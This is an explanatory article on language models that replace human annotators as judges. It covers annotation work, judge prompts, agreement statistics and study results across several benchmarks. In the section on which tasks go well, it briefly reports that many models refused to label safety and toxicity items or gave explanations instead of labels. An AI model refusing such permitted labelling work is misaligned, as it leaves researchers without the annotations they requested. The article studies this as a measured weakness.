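# Replacing human annotators with language model judges: reliability, bias and the effect on annotation workers

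## Annotation work and the models that now do it

Data annotation is the paid work of recording human judgements about text, images or other data in a form that computers can use. Much of annotators' work now involves text produced by language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers use human judgements of this text to find out whether a new model is better than the last one and to train the next. Since 2023, developers and academic researchers have given a growing share of this work to language models themselves. A language model prompted to rate, compare or grade text, in place of annotators or alongside them, is called a judge.

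### The work and its buyers

An annotator may read a question with two answers and pick the better one, or score a single answer from 1 to 5. Some annotators check the claims in an answer against outside sources. Others flag violent, sexual or hateful passages. A newer task is to list, before any grading, what a good answer must contain.

凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), the Chinese version of a report in The Verge and New York Magazine, describes the newer work through a former content marketer called Katya (a pseudonym). She joined several hundred people on a project run by Mercor, a San Francisco company that sells training data. They wrote questions a user might ask a chatbot, then an ideal answer to each, then a detailed list of the criteria that made the answer ideal. A single task took hours, and other workers reviewed the result. Managers called the buyer only "the client". On a later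 project, Katya graded conversations between a chatbot and its users, checking whether the chatbot had followed instructions and used a suitable tone.

凤凰网 traces the demand for written criteria to a difference between programming and most other work. A computer can automatically test whether code runs, so developers can train a model against that test. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write criteria that might serve as one. A judge can then apply those criteria to any number of answers.

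The companies that develop the models are the main customers. These companies, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, supplied about 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Few of them deal with annotators directly. For years the best-known go-between was Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace that opened in 2005 and closed in September 2026. Employers, whom the site called requesters, posted small tasks there, and more than 500,000 workers had at one time signed up, according to Kauffman (2026), who writes from the worker's side in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*.

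Other annotators work for contractors of the big technology companies, often with several firms between them and the company that makes the product. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, which draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, includes contract workers who rate search results for Google. Startups such as Surge AI, Turing and Mercor recruit white-collar professionals, usually as freelancers, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes recruits who include doctors, lawyers and engineers. Academic researchers tend to find annotators themselves, on freelance sites or among their students.

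### One call to a judge

A judge call is one request to a language model and one reply. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes the full wording of one such request. It begins with an instruction to act as an impartial judge of two answers to a user's question, then lists the criteria, which are helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The researchers also tell the model to disregard the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants. Their program then adds the question and both answers, marking where each begins and ends. The model writes a short comparison and ends with a bracketed letter that stands for the first answer, the second answer or a tie. The program extracts the letter and stores it.

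Some models do not keep to the required format. When Zheng and colleagues tried Vicuna-13B, a small open model, as a judge without further training, their program could not read 22.5% to 78.8% of its verdicts, depending on the prompt, often because the model had stated its preference in an ordinary sentence.

For questions with a right answer, the operator can add a reference solution to the judge prompt. On ten math problems, each judged with the answers in both orders, GPT-4 (then OpenAI's strongest model) passed a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials under the standard prompt. The failures fell to 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem first, and to 3 when the researchers had GPT-4 solve the problem in a separate call and then pasted its solution into the judge prompt. GPT-4 could solve some of these problems when it saw the question alone, but the wrong answers in the judge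 prompt misled it.

Language model judges differ in how much they write before giving a verdict. *JudgeBench* (2024), a test set for judges, covers one prompt that asks for the preferred answer without an explanation and another that has the model write its own answer before it evaluates the two candidates.

The format of the verdict can also vary. For example, a user might ask, "Why does pasta take longer to cook in the mountains? Answer in one sentence." Answer A reads, "Water boils at a lower temperature up there, so the pasta cooks in cooler water." Answer B reads, "Air pressure drops with height, so water boils below 100 °C. Give the pasta a few extra minutes."

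In pairwise comparison, the judge receives two answers and returns A, B or a tie. It might choose B because its explanation is fuller, or A because B is two sentences long. Either way, the operator receives only a letter, which doesn't show how close the decision was.

In direct scoring, the judge receives one answer at a time and scores it on a fixed scale. It may well give two answers that differ in quality the same score, such as 8 out of 10.

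In rubric grading the judge decides yes or no on each item of a written list. A list for this question, with plausible verdicts, might look like this:

| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| States that water boils at a lower temperature | yes | yes |
| Gives lower air pressure as the cause | no | yes |
| Keeps to one sentence | yes | no |
| Contains nothing false | yes | yes |

Each answer meets three of the four criteria. If the person who wrote the list counts the one-sentence rule double, A wins by four points to three. That person has then done much of the judging before the model reads the answers.

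An operator needs many verdicts to score a model. With pairwise comparison, a careful operator makes every comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers, and counts a win only if the same answer wins both times. This guards against position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. A model's win rate is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Six models form 15 pairs, so 80 questions require 1,200 comparisons and 2,400 calls. Direct scoring needs only 480 calls, one for each answer, and the operator then averages the scores. However, Zheng and colleagues warn that direct scoring may miss small differences, and that its scores are likely to shift more when the operator changes the judge model.

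Comparing every model with the same baseline answer reduces the number of calls to the judge. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) uses a set of 500 hard prompts on which GPT-4 compares each model's output with an answer from another version of GPT-4. The paper mainly proposes pooling the verdicts of several models. Rubric grading usually scores an answer by the share of criteria it meets, with or without weights. Developers also use such verdicts to train other models, which is called AI feedback.

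### Measuring agreement

To check a judge, researchers have annotators rate some of the same items and measure raw agreement, which is how often the judge and the annotators give the same label. They also need to know the inter-annotator agreement, which is how often two annotators agree with each other on those items, because a judge can't match every annotator when the annotators disagree.

Raw agreement has a known weakness. Two raters who assign labels at random will still coincide some of the time, and they coincide more often when one label is much commoner than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

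κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement, written as a share of all items. The correction comes from p_e, the share on which the two raters would coincide by luck alone, given how often each of them uses each label. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

Suppose an annotator and a judge sort 200 answers into "acceptable" and "harmful" and agree on 170 of them, which is 85%. If both use each label half the time, then p_e = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.35/0.50 = 0.70. If both instead call 90% of the answers acceptable and still agree on 85%, then p_e = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is 0.03/0.18, or about 0.17.

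In the second case, each rater flags 20 answers as harmful, but they have only 5 of these in common. A judge that never flagged anything would be useless, yet it would have higher raw agreement, at 90%. Comparing kappas across datasets is risky because the same 85% raw agreement can mean quite different things depending on the mix of labels.

Krippendorff's alpha uses the same idea but measures disagreement. It compares the raters' actual disagreement with the disagreement expected if their labels were shuffled randomly among the items. It works with more than two raters and with missing ratings. On a numerical scale, it can also treat a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5, which basic kappa cannot. A value below zero means that the raters disagree more than expected by chance.

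Agreement of any sort doesn't show that the verdicts are right. A judge can be reliable, giving the same verdict each time, without being valid, which means giving the right one. For example, a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly reliable. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) had Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, judge the same items several times. Its test–retest reliability, a measure of agreement with its own earlier verdicts, was 0.992, the highest in the study. But when every pair was shown in both orders, its verdicts were 19 percentage points away from an even split between the two positions. On JudgeBench, whose labels rest on objective correctness, its kappa was only 0.29. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, and the paper advises researchers to report a chance-corrected figure ahead of the raw one.

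### Three papers from 2023

The idea of using a general-purpose model as an annotator spread within a few months. Chiang and Lee submitted *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?* (2023) in January of that year and believed they were the first to propose the idea. They took 200 short stories by people and 200 by GPT-2, an older and much weaker model, all written in response to the same 200 prompts. Three certified English teachers, hired through the freelance site Upwork, rated each story from 1 to 5 for grammar, cohesion, likability and relevance to the prompt. Four language models received the same instructions and questions.

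The teachers rated the human stories higher than the GPT-2 stories on all four criteria, as did the two strongest models, ChatGPT and OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The two weaker models did not clearly rate either group higher. Chiang and Lee concluded that a good enough model can rate texts much as experts do. Their data support this for whole groups of stories, though the margins differed. On likability, the teachers gave the human stories 3.78 and the GPT-2 stories 2.59, while text-davinci-003 gave them 3.99 and 3.84.

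The teachers' average ratings and text-davinci-003's ratings matched only weakly on individual stories. Kendall's tau, a correlation that is 1 when two raters put all the stories in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated, ranged from 0.12 for grammar to 0.43 for relevance, both on the GPT-2 stories. The teachers' ratings were also a weak standard for comparison, because their alpha on likability was only 0.08 for the human stories and −0.21 for the GPT-2 stories. Text-davinci-003's alpha was about 0.5 on both sets, but this measures agreement among three answers from the same model.

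Paying one teacher to rate 200 stories cost US$140, while using the model cost less than US$5. Recruiting the teachers and collecting their ratings took over a week, while the model took a few hours. Chiang and Lee also saw an advantage in sparing people from reading violent or hateful text, which a model can do. They suggested using models for quick checks during development and keeping people for feedback before release.

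*ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, March 2023) compared ChatGPT with Mechanical Turk workers on labelling, the platform's staple work. Both labelled 6,183 tweets and news articles, most of them about content moderation on social media, using the same written instructions. The tasks included deciding whether a text was relevant, what topic it covered and what stance it took. Trained political science students supplied the benchmark labels. The researchers admitted only US crowd workers with Amazon's "Master" status and an approval rate above 90%.

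ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than crowd workers on average. A label from ChatGPT cost less than $0.003, about a thirtieth of the price on Mechanical Turk. Two crowd workers gave the same label 56% of the time, and two trained annotators did so 79% of the time. Two runs of ChatGPT agreed 91% of the time, or 97% when the researchers reduced the randomness of its output.

The 97% agreement between two runs of ChatGPT measures only how consistent the model is with itself, while the crowd workers' figure measures agreement between different people. On the simplest task, labelling texts as relevant or irrelevant, ChatGPT's accuracy ranged from 59% to 83% across the four sets of texts. Gilardi and colleagues also computed accuracy only on texts where both trained annotators had agreed, which removes the cases that people find hardest. But the crowd workers faced the same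 benchmark and did worse on most tasks.

Zheng and colleagues followed in June with the study that gave the method its common name, LLM-as-a-judge. Their benchmark, MT-Bench, consists of 80 questions that they wrote by hand, ten in each of eight categories, including writing, mathematics and coding. Every question has a follow-up. For example, one question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions, from the small LLaMA-13B to GPT-4. Fifty-eight annotators, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and cast around 3,000 votes. They earned $20 per 20 questions, about $35 an hour. GPT-4 judged all the pairs. The researchers also ran a second test using 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where unpaid visitors question two anonymous models and choose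 between them.

On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with the annotators 85% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 81% of the time. Both figures exclude ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped. On the first question of each pair, this removes about a third of the votes, leaving 859 of 1,343. With all votes included, agreement falls to 66% between GPT-4 and the annotators and 63% among the annotators. Random choice would give 50% agreement with two options and 33% with three, so GPT-4's kappa is about 0.70 without ties and 0.49 with them.

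A judge can also score slightly above the annotators' agreement with each other just by matching the majority vote, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. If three annotators vote A, A and B, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three annotators.

The choice of models also raised the agreement rate. GPT-4 and the annotators agreed about 70% of the time when two models were close in quality, and almost always when one was far better. MT-Bench had many unequal pairs because its models ranged from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4. A developer checking whether a new version of a model improves on last month's is usually comparing two models of similar quality, where the agreement rate is closer to 70%.

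## Studies in which models and people rate the same texts

Zheng and colleagues compared a few model judges with people on one set of 80 questions. Later researchers have also had models and annotators rate the same items, but with dozens of models and many more kinds of text.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues ran the largest comparison so far, collecting about 541,000 verdicts in March and April 2026. Their 21 model judges came from nine providers and all used the same pairwise prompt. The total includes verdicts from repeated runs and a bias audit.

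The study used three benchmarks. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons labelled with human preferences. JudgeBench supplied 350 pairs of answers to hard questions, in which one answer is objectively correct and the other is wrong. RewardBench supplied 2,981 pairs in which its makers had marked one answer as chosen and the other as rejected. Its makers built it to test reward models, which score answers while another model is in training.

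Some of the results, with raw agreement for MT-Bench only:

| Judge | MT-Bench, raw agreement | MT-Bench, kappa | JudgeBench, kappa | RewardBench, kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
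| Qwen 3 8B | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.62 |

Across all 21 judges, raw agreement on MT-Bench ranges from 0.79 to 0.85 and kappa from 0.38 to 0.51. On JudgeBench, kappa ranges from 0.27 to 0.88.

The judges' rankings change a good deal between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B is fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rises from seventeenth to fifth. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 stay in the top four on all three benchmarks.

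One reason is that the MT-Bench scores are close together. Only 0.03 of kappa separates the fifth judge from the fifteenth, so a tiny difference moves a judge several places. The benchmarks also test different abilities. A judge has to solve a hard mathematics problem, or at least check the solution, to find the correct answer. It can probably match people's preferences between two chatbot answers just by noticing which one is fuller or better organised.

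On JudgeBench, kappa rises from 0.31 for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 0.49 for GPT-4.1 and 0.61 for GPT-5.4. On MT-Bench, the three models' kappas are within 0.01 of each other, so a developer who tested judges only there would see no benefit in the newer ones. Norman and colleagues advise testing a judge on at least two benchmarks, one based on preference and one on correctness.

The researchers also switched off or cut short the step-by-step reasoning that many newer models do before answering. This made the judges easier to compare, but the results may understate how well those models judge hard problems in normal use.

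The standard program for loading RewardBench puts the chosen answer first in every pair, so the right label is always A. When one rater uses only one label, expected agreement equals observed agreement and kappa is zero, however good the other rater is. Norman and colleagues avoided this by randomising the order. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a study of risk prediction, the judge and the human raters agreed on nearly everything, but some kappas were zero because either the judge or the humans had given every response the same label.

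### How much of the gap is chance?

Norman and colleagues' main claim is that raw agreement overstates judges' ability by 34 to 41 percentage points on MT-Bench. They attribute this gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third because MT-Bench has three labels (A, B and tie). They conclude that raw agreement of 0.80 to 0.85 corresponds to a kappa near 0.48.

The kappa formula doesn't give 0.48. With chance agreement of one third, raw agreement of 0.80 gives a kappa of 0.70, and 0.85 gives 0.78. The raw figure also leaves out ties, so only two labels remain and chance agreement is about one half. Raw agreement of 0.85 then gives a kappa of 0.70, which is still far above 0.48.

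When both raters use each of two labels half the time, the gap between raw agreement and kappa equals the share of items on which they disagree. At 85% agreement, for example, the gap is 15 points. For the other two benchmarks, the table compares this expected gap with the actual one, averaged over the 21 judges.

| Benchmark | Mean raw agreement | Gap expected from chance | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|
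| MT-Bench | 83% | 17 points | 39 points |
| JudgeBench | 79% | 21 points | 24 points |
| RewardBench | 91% | 9 points | 10 points |

Chance explains nearly all of the gap on JudgeBench and RewardBench but less than half of it on MT-Bench, where it leaves about 22 points unexplained.

Ties can account for most of the remaining gap between raw agreement and kappa. If the researchers dropped ties from raw agreement but kept them in kappa, the two figures describe different sets of pairs. In *DIAL*, which presents a method for correcting judges with human votes, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) used 1,199 human labels from MT-Bench. Ties made up 357 of those labels (30%), but only 6.7% of the verdicts from their panel of 21 judges.

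Suppose annotators have a preference on 70% of pairs, and a judge agrees with them on 85% of those and never calls a tie. It then agrees with them on 60% of all pairs (0.70 × 0.85). Chance agreement is 35%, so kappa is 0.38. If the judge instead calls ties on 6.7% of pairs, all of which annotators also called ties, agreement rises to 66% and kappa to 0.48. In Norman and colleagues' results, the judges with raw agreement of about 0.85 have kappas between 0.44 and 0.51.

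This calculation is approximate because its tie rates come from a different panel of judges and a smaller set of labels. But it is consistent with GPT-4's kappas from 2023, which were about 0.70 without ties and 0.49 with them.

The headline figure therefore combines two separate weaknesses. On pairs where people had a preference, the judges' kappa is roughly 0.58 to 0.70, much better than 0.38 to 0.51. The judges are bad at recognising when people see no difference. Annotators are not good at this either. Their 63% agreement with each other on MT-Bench, ties included, gives a kappa of about 0.44, in the middle of the judges' range of 0.38 to 0.51. The advice to report kappa is still sound if it covers the same items as the raw figure.

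### Ties in people's ratings and in models' ratings

Missed ties matter less when the operator only wants to know which model is better. If a judge picks a winner at random whenever people would call a tie, a model's win rate becomes noisier and moves closer to 50%, but the better model should still come out ahead. Missed ties matter more when the operator wants to know whether users would notice any difference between two versions, because a judge that names a winner 93% of the time will overstate how often they would.

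The gap between people's and judges' tie rates varies between datasets. On Chatbot Arena, visitors called a tie or rejected both answers in 30% of the 7,738 votes that Cai and colleagues used, while the judges called ties in 6.6% of verdicts. On PandaLM, another collection of human preferences, both rates were about 11%. Tie rates also vary between judges, ranging from 0.4% to 14.5% on MT-Bench after the researchers had removed one model that called ties more than half the time.

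Human ties are also more common when the two models are close in quality. In the Chatbot Arena votes analysed in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), the median tie rate was 21.1% among pairs of models whose non-tied votes split almost evenly. How researchers count ties affects how many votes they need. In one part of the analysis, reliably detecting the better model took 186 judgements when ties were dropped, 300 when each tie counted as half a vote for each side, and 385 when every tie counted against the same model.

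Allowing ties can make a preference task hard even for strong models. *LLMAdBench* (2026) contains human preferences about advertisements placed inside chatbot answers, with A, B and tie as the options. Eight models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3, judged the same items without special training, and the best matched the human label only about half the time. A majority vote of all eight did worse than Qwen3-8B, a small model, after it was trained on human preferences. Five of the eight agreed closely with each other, so the vote provided less information than eight independent judgments would.

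With direct scoring, judges have the opposite problem and produce too many ties. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-5 could score answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. As a result, 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt got identical scores. When GPT-5 instead compared 7,000 pairs directly, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%. In 3,662 of these pairs, the scores had tied although the reference labels favoured one answer. GPT-5 picked the favoured answer in 78.5% of them when comparing directly, so it could often distinguish answers that it had scored the same.

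### Which tasks go well and which go badly

MT-Bench covers only chatbot answers, whereas JUDGE-BENCH combines 20 existing datasets with human ratings. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* and had 11 models rate the same items, over 70,000 in all. It is unrelated to JudgeBench, despite the similar name. Where possible, they gave the models the annotators' original instructions.

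The researchers used kappa for labels such as "grammatical" or "safe". For graded ratings they used Spearman's correlation, which, like Kendall's tau, compares how two raters order the items. On datasets with several annotators per item, they also estimated how well a single annotator matches the combined human rating, as an upper bound for a model.

GPT-4o did best overall, with an average kappa of 0.28 and an average correlation of 0.50. The averages hide very large differences between tasks:

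| What GPT-4o rated | Measure | GPT-4o | Single annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer follows the instruction, ordinary pairs | kappa | 0.84 | not available |
| The same, with pairs designed to mislead | kappa | 0.58 | not available |
| Whether a summary keeps to its source | kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Replies in the Topical Chat dialogues, labels | kappa | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations (DICES-990) | kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |
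| Safety of medical answers | kappa | 0.01 | not available |
| Reasoning steps in school mathematics | correlation | 0.82 | not available |
| Quality of generated recipes | correlation | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| English–German translation, 2020 set | correlation | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| English–German translation, 2023 set | correlation | 0.22 | not available |

Models did well where the instructions set a fairly definite test, such as whether an answer does what the user asked or whether a step in a calculation follows. They did badly on safety and toxicity, partly because many models refused to answer or gave an explanation instead of a label, and the researchers replaced these replies with random labels. Random labels pull kappa towards zero but shouldn't push it well below, so they probably don't explain why GPT-4o disagreed with the combined human label on DICES-990 more often than chance would predict.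 Even single annotators scored only 0.27 on that dataset, so the human label is a weak standard.

Agreement between models and people also depends on the quality being rated. All the models' ratings correlated weakly with people's ratings of how engaging a text was. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 did best on acceptability and verbosity, and two open models from Mistral did best on coherence and consistency. Asking the models to reason before answering did not consistently improve their results. All the models matched people better on text written by humans than on text generated by machines, which is a drawback because model judges mostly rate machine output.

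These models are from 2024 or earlier, but *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (November 2026) reports some of the same weaknesses. Twelve models scored counterspeech, or replies meant to challenge hateful posts, on four qualities, using three styles of prompt. Chance-corrected agreement with human ratings did not exceed 0.20 for any of the 144 combinations of model, quality and prompt style. The models came closest to people on coherence, while their ratings of a reply's suitability were almost unrelated to the human ones.

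Rank correlations in the same study looked much better, reaching 0.43, but a judge can rank replies much as people do and still give them quite different scores. When the prompt asked for reasoning first, many of the models gave every reply the same score, which makes any agreement meaningless.

### A test for human-like judges

In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025) built a test around this difference between correlation and agreement. In their example, a judge that always scores 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1 might have a correlation of 0.95 with people but a kappa of only 0.45.

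Researchers at the chipmaker NVIDIA had 54 models grade 1,994 answers to questions about documents. Graders compared each answer with a reference answer and decided whether it matched fully, partly or not at all. Three experienced annotators also graded every answer, after training and a trial phase that required 80% accuracy. Their average kappa with each other was 0.801, much higher than on MT-Bench.

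Models first needed a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, and 36 of the 54 passed. The researchers then computed

z = (κ_judge − μ) / σ

where κ_judge is the judge's average kappa with the three annotators, μ is the annotators' average kappa with each other, and σ is the standard deviation of the annotators' kappas. They called a judge "human-like" if z was between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if it was above 1. They found 23 human-like judges and 4 super-consistent ones.

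The finding that many models can grade against a reference about as well as a trained annotator seems solid. The evidence for dividing them into human-like and super-consistent judges is much weaker. Three annotators form only three pairs, so σ is calculated from three numbers, and it is very small. The super-consistent judges had kappas of 0.804 to 0.813, hardly different from the annotators' 0.801. GPT-4.5 was classed as human-like with a kappa of 0.806, although one super-consistent judge had a lower kappa. If the limit for z is 1.5 instead of 1, no judges count as super-consistent.

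Newer or larger models did not always do better in this study. Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024, had the highest correlation, 0.880, while the later GPT-5-chat had 0.809. Llama 3.1 8B, small enough to run on a good home computer, just passed with 0.800.

Small judges can do far worse on other tasks. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B score 300 answers from 0 to 100 without a reference answer. A version of GPT-2 wrote the answers, which covered facts, mathematics, reasoning, writing and following instructions. The judges' correlations with the average of nine annotators were 0.28 and 0.34, and LLaMA-3-8B's scores were on average 23 points too high. Disagreement among the annotators can't explain this, because their average correlation with each other was 0.97. That is unusually high for ratings of open-ended text, perhaps because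 many of GPT-2's answers were obviously bad.

### Judges released in 2026

Newer models have raised agreement on some tasks. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), a study of software that suggests improvements to user interfaces, GPT-5.4 had a kappa of 0.40 with the majority vote of experts. Its ratings were too generous, and adding one sentence to the prompt asking for conservative judgements raised the kappa to 0.48. GPT-5.5 reached 0.59. The average kappa between two experts was 0.72, so GPT-5.5 closed about half of the gap that remained after the prompt change.

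On tasks with a clear standard, recent model judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) includes a test of GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge of whether other models had recalled facts completely. It agreed with three graduate annotators on 90% to 93% of answers, with kappas of 0.82 to 0.88, and ranked the four models in the same order as they did. It scored all four slightly higher than the annotators did, by 1.4 points on average.

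In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), model judges graded proposed scientific laws, with similar results. Their agreement with the combined labels of five experts, measured by kappa, was 0.77 on whether a law was merely memorised, 0.82 on whether it was valid and 0.84 on its structure. All three values are within the range of agreement between pairs of experts.

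*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) is the broadest test of recent judges. Its ten models include GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Kimi K3. The models rated about 500 sentences for positive or negative feeling and about 500 others for toxicity, on several scales that the researchers converted to a range of 1 to 7. Ten human annotators rated each sentence in the first set, and 15 rated each sentence in the second.

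The judges' average ratings differed from the human averages by only 0.11 points. Errors on individual sentences were larger, because ratings that are too high and too low cancel out in an average. The typical error was 0.37 points for feeling. For toxicity, it was above half a point in 83% of the combinations of model, prompt and scale. The annotators also agreed less about toxicity (alpha 0.68) than about feeling (0.86). Even so, the judges' toxicity ratings were much closer to people's than those of two widely used toxicity classifiers. This suggests progress since the poor safety results in JUDGE-BENCH, although single sentences are an easier test than whole conversations.

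Across twelve combinations of prompt and scale, five different models ranked first for feeling and six for toxicity. GLM-5.3 ranked first in four of the toxicity combinations and ninth in two others. A ranking of judges from a single set-up may therefore depend more on the set-up than on the models.

### Shared mistakes and close calls

Llama 3.3 70B matched human preferences on MT-Bench about as well as the best judges, but on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, its kappa was only 0.28. Bavaresco and colleagues point out that a model and an annotator may agree because they share a bias. For example, if both rate confident language highly, they will agree more often on answers that are confident and wrong.

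Human labels are less fixed than agreement rates suggest. When annotators on MT-Bench disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them its verdict. The annotators called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. Some had probably overlooked an error, while others may have been swayed by a well-written explanation. Both kinds of case lower the judge's agreement rate, and the rate can't be used to tell them apart.

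Two raters can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compares models and people on moral questions. The strongest models had kappas of about 0.85 with the human majority, but they often selected different reasons for their verdicts than people did. A judge like this may disagree with people on new cases where those reasons lead to different verdicts.

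An average can also hide errors on the hardest items, as Vaugrante and Hagendorff's other experiment illustrates. Their judges were given the correct answers to very difficult exam questions and decided whether 600 responses were correct. Average accuracy was 96.5%, or about 21 errors per judge. The judges were unanimous on 429 items and nearly unanimous on another 124. For these items, the researchers treated the majority verdict as correct, so a mistake that most judges shared would not be counted as an error.

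That left 47 ambiguous items, which they settled by hand. Between 2 and 12 of the 21 errors were on items with near agreement, so the average judge must have been wrong on roughly 18% to 40% of the ambiguous ones. Switching to a different judge model changed the verdict on 4.1% of all items and on 36.5% of the ambiguous ones.

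## Comparisons with experts, crowd workers and people who disagree

Most of the annotators on MT-Bench were graduate students comparing chatbot answers to general questions. For specialist work, a developer wants to know whether a model judge rates answers as a doctor, lawyer or researcher would. Experts often disagree with each other, and ordinary people often disagree about whether a post is offensive. A model judge can therefore agree closely with one set of human ratings and poorly with another.

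### Doctors and other professionals

For OpenAI's medical benchmark, *HealthBench*, Arora, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 262 physicians with experience in 60 countries write 48,562 criteria for grading answers in 5,000 conversations about health. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, positive for something an answer should contain and negative for something harmful. GPT-4.1 then checks whether an answer meets each criterion.

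The researchers checked this grader on 34 criteria that several physicians had agreed were important, such as whether an answer sends the user to emergency care when necessary. They compared GPT-4.1's decisions with those of physicians, and each physician's decisions with those of other physicians. GPT-4.1 did better than the average physician in five of the seven themes, and better than at least a third of the physicians in all seven.

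That is a good result on a narrow task. The physicians had already done the hardest part, deciding what matters in an answer. The check also left out the criteria written for single conversations, which make up nearly all of the 48,562. GPT-4.1 comes from the company whose models it grades, and a model may overrate its own work. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) found this bias in feedback on students' programming answers.

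OpenAI's GDPval benchmark requires harder judgements, because the grader compares two whole pieces of work. In *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues collected tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals in each field compared a model's output with another professional's, without knowing which was which. On the 220 public tasks, an automated grader agreed with the human graders 66% of the time, while the human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time. Guessing would give about 50%, so the grader's margin over chance was about three quarters of the professionals' margin. OpenAI lets researchers use the grader but does not treat it as a replacement for experts.

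### Law students and the European Court of Human Rights

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) tested language model judges on legal argument. They gave GPT-5.4 the facts of recent freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked it to reason to a ruling. The Court decides such cases in four steps, asking whether the state interfered with free expression, whether the interference was lawful, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society.

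Three senior law students trained in the Court's case law rated GPT-5.4's answers in 22 cases, with the Court's reasoning in front of them for comparison. They noted whether each step was present, scored its comprehensiveness from 1 to 5, and scored the whole answer for conciseness. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro judged the answers using the same instructions.

The judges matched the students 96% to 98% of the time on whether a step was present, but agreement on comprehensiveness was much lower. For those scores, the three judges had an alpha of 0.41 with each other, the three students had an alpha of only 0.09, and each judge's correlation with the students' average score was between 0.16 and 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are consistent with "a shared model pattern" and not with human judgement.

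The students' scores are probably too noisy to support such a strong conclusion. Nearly all of them were 4s and 5s, so the students were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but the small differences in one student's scores were mostly unrelated to those in another's. By a standard reliability formula, even a judge that scored the true quality of every step perfectly would correlate with the average of three such scores at only about 0.48. GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 is about two thirds of that. The evidence of a real mismatch is stronger for Claude Opus 4.7, whose correlation was 0.16.

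The judges' ratings also agreed closely only on comprehensiveness. On conciseness, their alpha was 0.08, slightly below the students' 0.11, because DeepSeek V4 Pro was lenient and Claude Opus 4.7 was strict. Yet the experiment was designed to find the best of three prompts, and the students and all three judges ranked the prompt with an expert's step-by-step instructions first and the prompt without guidance last.

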